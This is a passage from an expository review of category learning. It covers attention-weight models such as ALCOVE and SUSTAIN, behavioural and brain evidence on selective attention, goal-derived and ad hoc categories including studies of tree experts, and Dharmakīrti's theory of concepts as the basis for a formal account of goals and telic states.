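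Δ*w* = −λ × error × *c* × Σ (link × activity × difference)

where λ is the learning rate for attention, the sum runs over all the examples, and the difference is 1 if an example differs from the black triangle on that feature and 0 if it does not. For colour, only the white examples differ, and their negative links were pulling the answer the wrong way. Paying more attention to colour would make them less active. With λ = 0.1, the weight for colour rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

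The two squares differ in shape from the object being shown, so more attention to shape would make both less active. That would increase the error, because the black square was helping the answer more than the white square was harming it. The weight for shape therefore falls to 0.49. (Unlike Nosofsky's weights, ALCOVE's need not add up to 1.) The other three objects would produce the same changes, and over many trials the model comes to rely on colour. Attention does not change on the first trial, because all the links are zero. The model has to associate some examples with categories before it can learn which features to attend to.

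SUSTAIN, a model that Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, stores clusters of similar objects instead of every example. It starts with a single cluster at the first object presented. Each later object activates the existing clusters according to its similarity to them, and the most active one determines the predicted category. If the prediction is right, that cluster moves towards the object and so comes to resemble the average of its members. If the prediction is wrong, SUSTAIN adds a new cluster at that object.

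SUSTAIN also has attention weights, but it increases them for features on which objects closely match their clusters. So feedback determines which objects are grouped, and the consistency within each group determines which features get attention. Two clusters are enough for Type I, where shape and size average out within each cluster, and four are enough for Type II. Type VI needs eight, one for each object, which fits how slowly people learn it.

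By 2005, according to Kurtz, only three published models had reproduced the original order of difficulty. These were ALCOVE, SUSTAIN and RULEX, which tries simple rules first and then memorises the exceptions. Because such different models can match the same learning curves, the curves are weak evidence that people have attention weights. Researchers have therefore looked for more direct signs of attention in people's eye movements, choices and brain activity.

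### Watching attention change

In *Eyetracking and Selective Attention in Category Learning* (2005), Bob Rehder and Aaron Hoffman displayed each feature at a different place on the screen so that an eye tracker could record which features people looked at. As the attention models predict, by the end of training people looked mostly at one feature in Type I and two in Type II, and continued to look at all three in the types that required them.

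Early on, people looked at all three features, even while their answers suggested that they were testing rules about only one. They narrowed their gaze only after they had stopped, or nearly stopped, making mistakes. ALCOVE should narrow its attention earlier, because it changes its weights most when its errors are large. The delay fits better with the idea that people first find a solution and then stop collecting information they no longer need. It may not rule out ALCOVE, though, because the model may still have some error to correct after its choices are right, and people can look at a feature without giving it any weight.

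Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, inferred attention from response times instead. People tend to slow down when a feature they are attending to changes from one trial to the next. As participants learned a category defined by one feature, changes in that feature slowed them more and changes in the other two slowed them less. In this study, attention became more selective during learning, but response times may reflect a change in how people use features that happens before they stop looking at the irrelevant ones.

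Yael Niv and colleagues studied attention during reward learning in *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms* (2015). Participants repeatedly chose among three objects that differed in colour, shape and pattern. In each game, only one of these features affected the reward. Choosing the object with a particular value of that feature, such as red, usually but not always led to a reward, so participants could not identify the right value from a single outcome. The relevant feature changed from game to game.

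The model that best predicted people's choices gave each feature value a number and added up the three numbers for each object. After each outcome, it adjusted the chosen object's numbers to reduce the prediction error and let the numbers for all other feature values decay towards zero. The decay concentrates learning on the features a person keeps choosing. This model predicted choices better than a model without decay or an ideal statistical learner that used all the evidence. Brain scans linked the process to areas involved in controlling attention, including the intraparietal sulcus and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. People thus seemed to narrow down the features as they learned, losing some useful information.

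Michael Mack, Bradley Love and Alison Preston (2016) tested whether attention changes how the brain represents objects. In *Dynamic updating of hippocampal object representations reflects new conceptual knowledge*, people in a brain scanner sorted the same pictures of insects by different rules, so that features irrelevant under one rule became relevant under another. The researchers fitted the SUSTAIN model to each person's answers and used it to predict which insects that person would treat as similar under each rule.

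Activity patterns in the front part of the left hippocampus, a region important for memory, matched these predictions. Insects that shared the features relevant to the current rule produced more similar patterns, and the similarities changed when the rule did. The pictures stayed the same throughout, as they did for Freedman's retrained monkey, so their appearance can't explain the change. The match supports SUSTAIN's description of what people learned, although another model that predicted the same similarities would fit the scans equally well.

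People also attend to features that feedback does not identify as useful. *Feature attention during learning and generalization* describes a model in which people attend both to features useful for the immediate goal and to features that have been consistent across past examples. A shopper can't use colour to tell chocolate cereal from chocolate crackers, because both are brown. But brown is consistent across chocolate cereals, so it becomes useful when the shopper has to tell chocolate cereal from wheat cereal.

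In two of the experiments, people learned to tell categories apart in one setting and were then asked to choose between categories they had never had to compare. Some relied mainly on the features that had been useful during the original learning, while others had also learned which features went together within each category, though the original task did not require it. An average over all participants would not describe either group well.

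### Features that learners never discover

Attending to too few features can keep a learner from discovering that others matter. Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis showed this in *The Limits of Learning* (2018). People in the study decided whether to approach or avoid cartoon bees. Approaching a friendly bee earned a reward, and approaching a dangerous one brought a loss. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features.

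If the dangerous bees are those with both stripes and double wings, someone stung by a few striped bees may decide to avoid all striped bees. Half of the striped bees are harmless, but the person never approaches one again and so never sees the evidence that wings matter. Rich and Gureckis found that people often settled on such one-feature rules when they learned the outcome only by approaching. People who saw the outcome for every bee, including those they avoided, were more likely to discover the second feature. The one-feature rule kept people safe, so they had no errors to learn from, but they missed the rewards from the harmless bees they avoided.

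Some people keep using a simple rule even with complete feedback. Rubruck and colleagues gave 207 people the Type V problem, using cartoon insects and a correction after every answer. A rule based on one feature correctly classified six of the eight insects, and the other two were exceptions. In the first block, people who saw a steady mixture of rule-following insects and exceptions got only 44% of the exceptions right. This was below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were applying the rule to insects it did not fit. By the final test, 44% of this group had learned the rule and its exceptions, but 30% still followed the rule alone.

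Other participants saw only rule-following insects at first, and the share of exceptions then rose to half. Of these participants, 65% learned both the rule and the exceptions. When the exceptions came early and then became rarer, only 19% did. Each insect appeared equally often overall in all three conditions, so the difference came from the order of the examples.

Rubruck and colleagues also trained one small network for each participant on the same sequence of insects. The networks had no attention weights and received all three features equally, yet they too learned the rule before the exceptions. A feature that has little influence on a network's internal activity produces only small corrections, so the network is slow to start using it again. As with people, more networks learned the exceptions when exceptions became more common (51%) than with a steady mixture (41%), and the fewest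 did when exceptions became rarer (29%). But fewer networks than people learned them under the most helpful order, and the networks, unlike people, lost some accuracy on the insects that followed the rule.

To test whether earlier learning makes features harder to recover, the researchers taught 1,027 more people either a one-feature category or a two-feature category like Type II before giving them Type V. Introducing the exceptions gradually helped both groups, but helped the one-feature group more. The same was true of the networks, whose internal activity after one-feature training varied along essentially one dimension. When the researchers kept the networks' internal layer from changing, the type of earlier training no longer affected how much gradual introduction helped. At least in the networks, then, the difficulty lies partly in how they represent the objects, not only in how they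 turn that representation into an answer.

### Learners do not start with equal weights

ALCOVE begins with the same attention weight for every feature, but people have preferences before an experiment starts. Sanborn and colleagues review evidence that these preferences depend on the features and the learner's age. People can easily attend to an object's size and ignore its colour, but they find it much harder to attend to a colour's brightness and ignore how vivid it is. When objects vary in features that people cannot easily separate, the Type II advantage disappears. It can disappear even for separable features, depending on which two matter.

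Children also have to learn to use single features. Three-year-olds struggled with Type I but did as well as adults on Type IV, where overall resemblance to the other members is a good guide. By age five, children learned Type I as well as adults, but eight-year-olds still did worse than adults on Type II. Training can also make adults better at separating brightness from vividness, so the features that an attention model starts with may themselves be learned.

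Sanborn and colleagues propose that people learn these preferences from the categories they encounter in everyday life. Pencils differ widely in colour but much less in shape, so experience with many such categories would teach a child to expect the members of a new category to vary more in colour than in shape. Their model has no attention weights and starts with no preferred features. After training on realistic categories, it reproduces the Type II advantage and several ways in which that advantage depends on the materials. On this account, the structure of everyday categories determines which features a learner is ready to consider, and feedback in an experiment then acts on those existing expectations.

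In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) compared such starting preferences in children and networks. They showed pairs of unfamiliar objects to 24 children aged five to seven and named the category for one, three or all six pairs. Each category depended on shape, size or surface pattern. In half of the categories, objects inside and outside the category differed only on the relevant feature, and in the other half they also differed on other features.

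The children found shape easiest. When the pairs also differed in irrelevant ways, they scored between 79% and 94% on shape but only 48% to 62% on size, where guessing would give 50%. An image-recognition network trained on the same pictures showed the opposite pattern, scoring 100% on size and 53% to 60% on shape. Naming more of the pairs improved the network's overall accuracy but did not reliably help the children.

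The comparison is slightly uneven because, for pairs without a name, the network received a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category, while the experimenter told the children only to look. But this extra information can't explain why the network did worse than the children on shape and better on size. The network and the children must have started with different tendencies, and a few labels were not enough to override them.

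### Whether feedback creates new features

All the attention models assume that the learner already has the relevant features and only needs to weight them. In *The development of features in object concepts*, Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998) argued that this assumption comes from how the experiments are designed. Experimenters build objects out of obvious features such as colour and shape, so participants never need to discover any. Outside the laboratory, a learner may face a category that depends on a feature they have never picked out before.

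One of their examples is an experiment by Schyns and Gregory Murphy with lumpy, rock-like objects. Before training, people disagreed about how to divide the objects into parts. All members of a category shared one group of neighbouring lumps, and the rest of each object was random. After learning the categories, people tended to outline the shared group as a part, even where creases in the surface suggested a different division. Schyns and colleagues thought it implausible that people already had a feature for every such group and had merely started attending to it. By their count, an outline with 20 bumps has 380 possible parts, even if each part has to be a continuous stretch.

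Schyns and Luc Rodet obtained stronger evidence with pictures of imaginary cells. Cells in category X contained a blob of one shape, *x*, and cells in category Y contained a blob of another shape, *y*. Cells in category XY contained *x* and *y* side by side. One group of participants learned X and Y before XY, and another group learned XY first. Afterwards, both groups could identify members of all three categories.

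The experimenters then showed both groups cells in which *x* and *y* were present but apart. People who had learned X and Y first put these cells in XY, as expected if they saw that category as *x* plus *y*. People who had learned XY first put them in X or Y, which suggests that they had learned the joined shape as a single feature. Both groups could recognise the separate blobs, so a difference in attention to *x* and *y* does not easily explain the result.

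Schyns and colleagues claimed that such features need not be derivable from the ones a person already had. Hummel and Kellman (1998), in *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, replied that the merit of this claim depends on what it means. If it means that nothing in the earlier visual system is sufficient to compute the new feature, it is absurd, because everything we see is computed from signals from the eyes. If it means only that the new feature is more than a weighted sum of old ones, it is plausible but unsurprising, because networks with several layers routinely form features of this kind.

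The joined blobs could well be a combination of this kind, since a network could have a unit that responds only when *x* and *y* touch. Kurtz found signs of something similar in Type II when he asked people, after training, to rate how similar pairs of objects looked. If people had only put more attention weight on each relevant feature, a match on either one should have raised the rating more than a match on the irrelevant feature, but all three had about the same effect. A match on both relevant features together was a better predictor, so people may have recoded the objects in terms of the combination.

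For combinations like these, much of the dispute over whether learning selects or creates features depends on what counts as an existing feature. If a learner is said to have every combination it could compute, feedback only selects among them. But a combination cannot guide behaviour, and attention cannot increase its weight, until some internal state responds to it. It therefore seems more useful to say that learning creates the feature from simpler ones.

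Hummel and Kellman were more interested in abstract invariants, such as being square. No finite list of patterns on the retina defines a square, since a new pattern could always be one too, and most details of any pattern are irrelevant to whether it is square. They said nobody had shown how people could learn such invariants from experience. They also stressed that people cannot learn every logically possible feature. For example, we notice relations between nearby parts more readily than between distant ones.

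A later set of online experiments tested an invariant of this kind, a pattern that stays the same when rotated. Each example was a sequence of four points on a four-by-four grid, and the three steps between the points defined its category. Some participants saw a star move between grid positions on the screen. For others, the grid's two dimensions were visual features, such as colour and spikiness, or properties of sounds. A 90-degree rotation would then turn a step towards red, for example, into a step towards spikier shapes.

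After training with correction, participants had to classify rotated versions of the patterns without feedback. Excluding those who answered at random, 35 of the 41 people who had learned positions recognised the rotated patterns, compared with none of the 38 who had learned visual features and none of the 26 who had learned sounds. The latter two groups had relied on changes in a single feature, and because this was enough to get every training answer right, the feedback had given them no reason to do otherwise.

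In another experiment, the training included patterns rotated by 90 degrees, so a single feature was no longer enough to answer correctly. Some participants had first practised the task with positions and learned to link each image or sound to a place on the screen. Of those who did not answer at random, 36 of 40 could then recognise new rotations of visual patterns, and 29 of 37 could do so with sounds. A comparison group practised with images and learned to link them to sounds. Most of this group guessed when tested with sounds, although the corrections they received penalised any one-feature strategy.

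Most of the comparison group had linked images to sounds accurately enough to show that they were using both features, so better attention to both does not explain the difference. People seem to have recognised the rotations by treating the features as places, an ability they already had from dealing with physical space. They could learn from correction that their answers were wrong, but for most of them this was not enough to learn the invariant they needed.

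## Diet foods, house fires and trees: categories organised by a purpose

People already know thousands of categories when they come to the laboratory, and psychologists can study these by asking which members are the best examples. In *Family resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Carolyn Mervis had people rate, on a seven-point scale, how good an example each thing was of its category, and had people list each thing's features. The best examples shared the most features with other members of their category and the fewest with members of neighbouring categories. Rosch and Mervis called this family resemblance.

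Dieciuc and Folstein's *Typicality* (2018) uses mammals as an example. A rabbit is typical because, like most mammals, it has fur, warm blood and milk. A hairless rabbit is less typical because it lacks a feature most mammals have. A platypus is also less typical, because it shares its bill and webbed feet with animals that are not mammals.

Rosch and Mervis also built artificial categories so that they could control how many features each member shared with the others. People again rated the members with the most shared features as the most typical, and learned them more easily. Rosch and Mervis concluded that a category's best examples reflect correlational structure, the way features cluster in the world. On this view, which birds seem typical to a person depends little on what that person wants from birds.

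### Things to save from a fire

*Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) described categories that do not fit this account. One is things to take from one's home during a fire, which includes children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. These have almost nothing in common except that someone would want to save them. The dog has far more in common with other mammals, most of which are not in the category. Barsalou called a category ad hoc if it cuts across correlational structure in this way and most people rarely think of it.

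Barsalou found that people distinguished better from worse members of such categories as clearly as they do in ordinary categories. He gave them eight categories, including "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" and "things that could fall on your head". For each, they read a short description of a situation, picked out the members from six items and ranked all six by how well they fitted.

The two kinds of category differed in how strongly their names and members were linked in memory. The words "oak", "maple" and "pine" readily bring "tree" to mind, and "furniture" brings "chair" to mind. Barsalou found that links in both directions were much weaker for ad hoc categories. People had therefore not taken their rankings from a store of familiar examples, and since the members hardly resembled one another, it was unclear what the rankings were based on.

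### Three explanations of typicality

Barsalou compared three possible answers in a 1985 paper, *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure in categories*. Central tendency is a member's average similarity to the other members, which Rosch and Mervis called family resemblance. An *ideal* is a feature value that would best serve the category's goal, such as zero calories for foods to eat on a diet. Frequency of instantiation is how often people come across something as a member of the category. Potatoes are a common food, but dieters may seldom come across them as diet food.

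In the first experiment, Barsalou measured how well each of these three predicted people's typicality ratings, in ordinary categories such as vegetables and in goal-derived ones such as clothes to wear in the snow. (Goal-derived categories include both ad hoc ones and those that people have used often enough to remember.) The three can overlap, since a food very low in calories may also be one that dieters often eat, so Barsalou used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related when others are held constant.

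In ordinary categories, central tendency predicted the ratings most strongly, as Rosch and Mervis would expect. But ideals also mattered. People judged vegetables, for example, partly by how nutritious they were. In goal-derived categories, ideals and frequency both predicted the ratings, but central tendency made no difference once they were held constant. The best example of clothes to wear in the snow is a down jacket, which is unusually warm but isn't the garment most like the others.

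Correlations cannot show that ideals cause the ratings, so in the second experiment Barsalou changed the context and kept the members the same. People learned about invented individuals who differed in habits such as how often they jogged. Some were told that the individuals were physical education teachers, which made jogging relevant, and they rated members as more typical the closer they came to the ideal. Others were told that the same individuals were computer programmers, and they rated members as more typical the closer they were to the average. Typicality therefore depends on what people think a category is for, as well as on the features of its members.

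An extreme best example doesn't always indicate a goal. Dieciuc and Folstein point out that a member with an extreme value may also be the one least like the members of a rival category, which would make it typical on Rosch and Mervis's account too. Turner and Wasserman's pigeons also did best on patches far from the opposite category, presumably without having an ideal. Barsalou's case for ideals is stronger because people need snow clothes to be warm, and because changing the apparent purpose changed the ratings.

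### Building a category from a plan

Learning from examples does not easily explain an ideal such as zero calories. Almost all foods have calories, so the average of the foods dieters eat would be above zero. In *Ad Hoc Categories*, an encyclopedia entry summarising his later theory, Barsalou (2026) argues that people compose goal-derived categories from what they already know.

A person planning a holiday starts with a general outline of a trip, which Barsalou calls a frame, with slots for a destination, a means of transport and things to pack. The person then refines a slot by adding constraints, which a candidate must meet, and optimisations, which make some candidates better than others. Someone in Glasgow might want a destination they can reach by train, with as few stops as possible. The refined slot works as a concept. It picks out a category that might include Inverness, London, Brussels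 and Paris, and the person chooses from it.

This explains how a category can have better and worse members before anyone has seen an example. The constraint determines which cities belong to the category, and the optimisation ranks them. Other features, such as a city's size or language, don't affect membership or ranking because they make no difference to the plan.

The traveller would have learned to ignore the same features by trial and error, as people did when sorting Shepard's eight objects. In Barsalou's account, the planner uses the goal to select the relevant features in advance, without feedback on each trial. The planner can do this only because they already know that trains run only to some cities. Someone must have learned, by experience or from another person, which features matter for the goal. Planning therefore still depends on earlier feedback, but it lets a person apply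 old lessons to a combination of features that nobody has ever rewarded.

It also leaves the planner exposed to mistaken beliefs. If a dieter wrongly thinks that brown bread has fewer calories than white, their category of diet foods will include brown bread from the start, and they may not notice the error unless something in the results points to the bread.

Repeated use turns some of these categories into permanent ones. In the model of memory that Barsalou proposed in 1983, the link between two ideas grows stronger the more often and the more recently a person has thought of them together. Someone who packs a suitcase every week no longer has to work out what belongs in it. A category that a whole culture needs may get its own word. Barsalou argues that "food" is such a category, because it includes only the plants, animals and manufactured things that people can eat. "Buyer", "merchandise"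 and "payment" likewise name slots in the frame for buying.

### How tree experts sort trees

Trees should favour Rosch and Mervis's account, because trees share many features and nobody designed them for a purpose. In *Categorization and reasoning among tree experts* (1997), Douglas Medin, Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Scott Atran studied how people's jobs affect their knowledge of trees. The 24 experts they tested were taxonomists, who worked mainly in research and education, landscapers, who choose trees to suit a site, and maintenance workers, who plant, prune and remove trees in parks. Each expert received cards naming 48 species found around Chicago and was asked to put together the trees that "go together by nature". The experts then combined their groups into larger ones, divided them into smaller ones and explained each grouping.

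The experts as a whole most often grouped trees by biological relationship and physical form, and they agreed enough for the researchers to treat the sorts as reflecting a shared view of which trees are similar. The taxonomists followed scientific classification almost exactly (a correlation of 0.97) and made no groups based on use. Landscapers made the most use-based groups, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. Maintenance workers' main use-based group was weed trees, which have weak wood that breaks in the wind, drop fruit and large leaves that block gutters, or sprout where nobody wants them.

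Weed trees are a category much like the things in Barsalou's suitcase. Box elder, white mulberry and tree of heaven are not closely related, but they belong together because they all cause trouble. The instructions were to group trees that go together by nature. This may well have discouraged groups like weed trees, but some experts made them anyway.

Later in the study, the experts reasoned about which trees would share a newly discovered property. The maintenance workers relied on the same groupings they had used when sorting. The landscapers, who had sorted partly by use, switched to biological relationships. One person can evidently group the same trees in more than one way and choose a grouping to suit the task.

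### What makes a good example of a tree

Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 of these experts and 20 university students to rate how good an example of a tree each of the 48 species was, using Rosch and Mervis's instructions. They compared the ratings with several possible predictors. They used the earlier sorts to calculate each tree's similarity to the others and its weediness score, which was the number of experts who had put it in a group of weed trees. They took heights from field guides.

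With the other factors held constant, the experts' ratings had a partial correlation of −0.59 with weediness, 0.54 with height and 0.35 with similarity to other trees. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the remaining variation each factor accounts for, about 35%, 29% and 12%. The article's text gives the correlations themselves as percentages. The experts' best examples therefore tended to be tall trees that caused little trouble, and resemblance to other trees mattered less.

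The three professions differed somewhat:

| Partial correlation with typicality | Maintenance workers | Landscapers | Taxonomists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Weediness | −0.55 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| Similarity to other trees | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Height did not reliably predict the maintenance workers' ratings, and similarity reliably predicted only theirs. These differences come from small groups, with only five taxonomists, and the groups' overall ratings still correlated at between 0.75 and 0.81. Weediness predicted lower ratings in all three professions, which is surprising for the taxonomists because they had made no use-based groups when they sorted the trees. The weediness scores that predicted their ratings must have come entirely from the other two professions.

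According to Lynch and colleagues, the best examples were trees of extreme height, but their list of species supports a weaker claim. The five highest-rated species (white oak, sugar maple, bur oak, northern red oak and American elm) average about 65 feet, compared with about 51 for the whole sample, and the red oak is shorter than average. The two tallest species ranked only 22nd and 29th. Eleven experts had called one of them, the eastern cottonwood, a weed tree, but nobody had called the other, the little-leaf linden, a weed tree. The three worst examples were all 17 feet or shorter.

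Height is also hard to connect with a goal. Tall trees might give better shade, but the experts rarely mentioned shade. Lynch and colleagues suggest that height might matter because it distinguishes trees from shrubs, an explanation based on correlational structure. However, they note that taller species got better ratings across the whole range of heights, not only near the boundary with shrubs. Even so, weediness is much better evidence than height that a purpose can shape a natural category.

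The same species can also be a weed for one purpose and not for another. The experts ranked the sugar maple second, but local ecologists, who did not take part, regard it as a destructive weed because its shade kills oak seedlings in native woodland. The tree's features are the same for both groups, but only the ecologists care about this effect of its shade.

The only reliable predictor of the students' ratings was how familiar a tree's name was, with a partial correlation of 0.88. Few students had heard of the Amur maple, yet they rated it the best example of a tree, probably because they knew other maples. The experts ranked it, at about 17 feet fully grown, 46th. Lynch and colleagues did not directly measure which trees the students found similar, so the study does not rule out that resemblance also influenced the students' ratings.

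Goals affect typicality in other natural categories too. Atran asked Itza' Maya people in Guatemala which birds were the "true" birds, and they named the wild turkey, which they valued for its meat and its beauty. American students chose small perching birds, which resemble other birds most. Dieciuc and Folstein also describe a study of expert fishermen in Wisconsin, in which Menominee fishermen considered sturgeon and trout the most typical fish, while those of European descent chose the game fish they prized. Exposure to different fish is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers measured central tendency separately for each group.

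These studies measure which members of a category people consider best, not where they draw its boundary. An expert asked for a good example of a tree might name a tree that is good to have, so weediness may lower a tree's rating without making the expert less certain that it is a tree. The sorting study avoids this problem because purpose affected which trees people grouped together, although biological relationships still accounted for most of the groups.

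### Whether all concepts are ad hoc

If a purpose can change even what counts as a good tree, perhaps nobody has a fixed concept of a tree. In *Ad hoc cognition*, Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) propose that people construct every concept, category and word meaning anew each time they use it, from whatever the physical, social and linguistic context brings to mind. On their view, concepts may only seem stable. Barrett and Miller's claim that the brain assembles its categories anew each time is similar. Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026), in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, have since used the idea to reinterpret research on how language affects thought.

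Context affects how people judge ordinary categories. Dieciuc and Folstein describe an experiment by Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben in which people rated milk a more typical drink than tea when they read about a truck stop selling doughnuts, and the reverse when they read about a mid-morning break. In another experiment, by Wenchi Yeh and Barsalou, people listed the features of various categories. On average, only 40% of the features on one person's list appeared on another's. When the same people repeated the task two weeks later, 67% of their features matched their earlier lists.

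Neither figure rules out a stable store of knowledge. A person who knows fifty things about birds and writes down ten will produce a different list each time, even if the fifty never change. Yeh and Barsalou's typicality ratings were steadier. Ratings that the same person gave two weeks apart correlated at 0.81 even without a specified context, and at 0.88 with one.

Brain damage provides more direct evidence that people store some knowledge about categories. In semantic dementia, the front part of the temporal lobe gradually wastes away and patients lose their knowledge of what things are. They forget what is unusual about a thing before they forget what it shares with similar things. Patients have drawn a rhinoceros without a horn, a camel without a hump and a duck with four legs. These errors would be hard to explain if the patients had no lasting record of which features usually go together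 in animals.

Casasanto and Lupyan could reply that stored knowledge is only the material from which a person constructs a concept at the time. *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework* accepts both parts of this reply and distinguishes stored concepts, which are stable enough to collect new information, from concepts in use, which depend on the context. Dieciuc and Folstein similarly distinguish typicality stored in long-term memory from typicality that people work out for a particular task. If a concept can be either an ability or a passing state, much of the dispute is about which of the two to call a concept.

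In the 1980s Barsalou had already argued that people represent every category differently from one occasion to the next. He objects to calling this variation "ad hoc", because the term then no longer distinguishes the categories that serve a goal by cutting across the features that tend to occur together. A person may think of birds a little differently at a feeder and at a poultry market, but feathers, wings and beaks occur together in the animals on both occasions. People group the dog, the stereo and the blanket only when they need to decide what to save from a burning house.

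## Dharmakīrti and telic states: grouping things by the goal they serve

Barsalou thought that only some categories group things by purpose. Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher who lived in India in the sixth or seventh century, thought that the members of any category have nothing real in common, and that people treat different things as the same because of what the things do. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) started from his theory in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* to develop a mathematical account of how an agent's goals shape the distinctions it makes.

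### Only particulars are real

In philosophy, a "universal" is a property that many things could share, such as blueness, and a "particular" is a single thing at one place and time. Tom Tillemans explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011) that Dharmakīrti accepted only particulars as real, because only they can cause anything. For example, smoke comes from a particular fire rather than from fire in general.

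Dharmakīrti's school also found universals absurd, because a universal would have to be one thing present in many places. A later Buddhist writer, Paṇḍit Aśoka, joked that anyone who sees five fingers on a hand and adds a sixth thing, "fingerhood", might as well add horns to the top of his head.

If blueness does not exist, it is unclear why people agree about which things to call blue. Dharmakīrti's predecessor Dignāga answered with the theory of *apoha*, or exclusion. He argued that the word "blue" applies to a thing because the thing differs from everything that is not blue. Buddhists of this school did not count a mere difference as a further object in the world, so they could appeal to it without accepting universals. Their rival Kumārila objected that the theory was circular, since nobody can know what is not blue without first knowing what blue is. Dharmakīrti replied that his opponents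 faced the same difficulty, because understanding any word means knowing what it leaves out as well as what it covers. He also changed the theory to rely less on exclusion and more on causes.

### From many blue things to one judgement

Suppose someone looks at several blue things. Each causes a different image in the person's mind, but each image, together with the person's habits, leads to the judgement "This is blue". The person groups the things that lead to this judgement and leaves out red things, which do not. The word itself comes from a convention. Somebody once chose to call a sample "blue", and later speakers kept up the practice.

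The judgement always contains a mistake, because the person treats a general picture their mind has made as a feature of the things outside. Dharmakīrti considered this mistake necessary, because someone who noticed every difference between blue things could never apply what they had learned from one to another.

Exclusion is still part of this account. Every particular differs from everything else, so a person could set it apart in endless ways. In one of Dharmakīrti's examples, a single sound is both "produced by effort" and "audible". McAllister explains in *Ratnakīrti's Proof of Exclusion* that the first description separates the sound from things with other causes, such as lightning, and the second from things that do not cause hearing. The two descriptions do not name two parts of the sound.

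Prueitt (2023), in *Apoha*, argues that a person's habits and goals determine which of these differences count. Dharmakīrti imagines someone whose father is also his teacher. The son sees him approaching and thinks "My father is coming", although "My teacher is coming" would be just as true. In another example, the same body gives rise to the concepts "corpse", "desirable woman" and "food", which Prueitt attributes to an ascetic meditating on death, a necrophiliac and a dog. The dog ignores the body's difference from the dead bird it ate yesterday, but not its difference from the firewood stacked beside it.

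People cannot group things however they like, though. Someone may take mother-of-pearl for silver because the two look alike, but it will not do what silver does. According to Prueitt, Dharmakīrti held that people can confirm a judgement by its results, as when what they took for fire warms them or what they took for food nourishes them. This is feedback in the same sense as for the mushroom foragers, and it depends on what the particular things can do.

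### Whether "the same effect" is itself a universal

Dharmakīrti's opponents argued that he had brought universals back under another name. If all blue things have the power to cause the same judgement, then they have that power in common.

Dharmakīrti used the example of plants that relieve fever. Several plants do this, but nobody can point to a shared feature that explains why. Each plant works in its own way, by its own power. They are united only by their difference from plants that do not relieve fever. Similarly, each blue thing causes the judgement "This is blue" by its own power.

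This deals with the causes, but the effects are particulars too. Two patients' recoveries are separate events, and so are two judgements that something is blue. Dharmakīrti also needs a reason for calling the effects the same. On Prueitt's reading, the goal provides one. A patient who wants the fever to go down can ignore any differences between recoveries that have no bearing on that wish. An opponent could then ask what makes Monday's wish and Tuesday's wish the same. Eventually Dharmakīrti has to accept as a basic fact that minds treat some things alike, just as his opponents have to accept that one universal can be in many places.

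Even if universals exist, the plants show that a category can be useful to a learner when its members share no feature the learner could detect. Pigeons similarly learn one response to two kinds of picture that look nothing alike. In such cases, the learner groups things by the result they lead to.

### Causal power or human purpose

Dharmakīrti calls what real things do *arthakriyā*, which can mean either exerting causal power or achieving a purpose. Scholars disagree about how far he had human goals in mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Dharmakīrti*, Tillemans calls it highly unlikely that Dharmakīrti thought things are just what people use them for. Some commentators did explain the term through human goals, such as heating food over a fire. But Dharmakīrti's school often used it for purely physical or biological powers, such as a seed's power to produce a sprout,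 and a real thing must have some causal power whether or not anyone cares about the result.

John Dunne gives purposes a larger role. In *Foundations of Dharmakīrti's Philosophy* (2004), he translates *arthakriyā* as "telic function", from the Greek *telos* (purpose), and discusses the primacy of human aims in Dharmakīrti's theory of knowledge. Prueitt likewise holds that concepts mainly serve to identify things as the same because similar things have affected one's goals in the same way before. In a passage she translates, Dharmakīrti asks what point there is in analysing something that cannot accomplish one's goal.

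Tillemans and Prueitt are partly answering different questions, since his warning is about what makes a thing real, while Prueitt is explaining why a person groups some real things and not others. Seeds can sprout without anyone wanting them to, and a farmer can still group them by whether they produce something edible. Tillemans also accepts that Dharmakīrti had a practical test for justified belief. Someone can be sure they saw a vase and not an illusion once it has held water as they expected and wished. But his account of how people come to judge that things are blue does not mention any goal that blue things serve. The claim that goals shape every concept is therefore stronger than Dharmakīrti's causal theory requires.

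Amir and colleagues adopt the goal-centred reading. In their example, a thirsty person counts various objects as cups because each would serve for drinking, although the objects share no fundamental similarity. Dharmakīrti would presumably add that each object must actually be able to hold water, so a sieve would not count as a cup however thirsty the person was.

### Goals as rankings and states as ties

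In their framework, an *experience* is a sequence of observations and actions, such as everything a person sees and does on a walk. The agent's *policy*, π, gives the probability of each possible action after what has happened so far. The environment, *e*, does the same for each possible observation. The probability of a whole experience is the product of these probabilities over all its steps:

*P*(experience) = Π *e*(observation | past) × π(action | past, observation)

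If the environment stays the same, each policy produces one probability distribution over experiences. This distribution describes what tends to happen to an agent that follows that policy.

A *goal* is a preference ordering over such distributions. For any two, it specifies which is better or that they are tied. A *telic state* is the set of all distributions tied with a given one, and the goal's *telic state representation* is the division of all distributions into these sets. Amir, Yael Niv and Langdon had already given these definitions in *States as goal-directed concepts* (2023).

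The main example is a walk from home to a park by any of six routes. If the walker only wants to reach the park, all six are equally good and form a single state. If the walker also wants coffee, and only some routes pass a favourite café, the walker has a reason to distinguish between them, and the same six routes split into two states, those that pass the café and those that don't.

This version treats each route as a separate experience, while the full definition applies to probabilities. Suppose that two of the six routes pass the café. A walker who picks a route by rolling a die will get coffee on a third of walks, and one who tosses a coin between a café route and a route that doesn't pass the café will get it on half. The two policies tie if the goal is to reach the park, since both always lead there, but the coin toss is better if the goal is to get coffee as often as possible.

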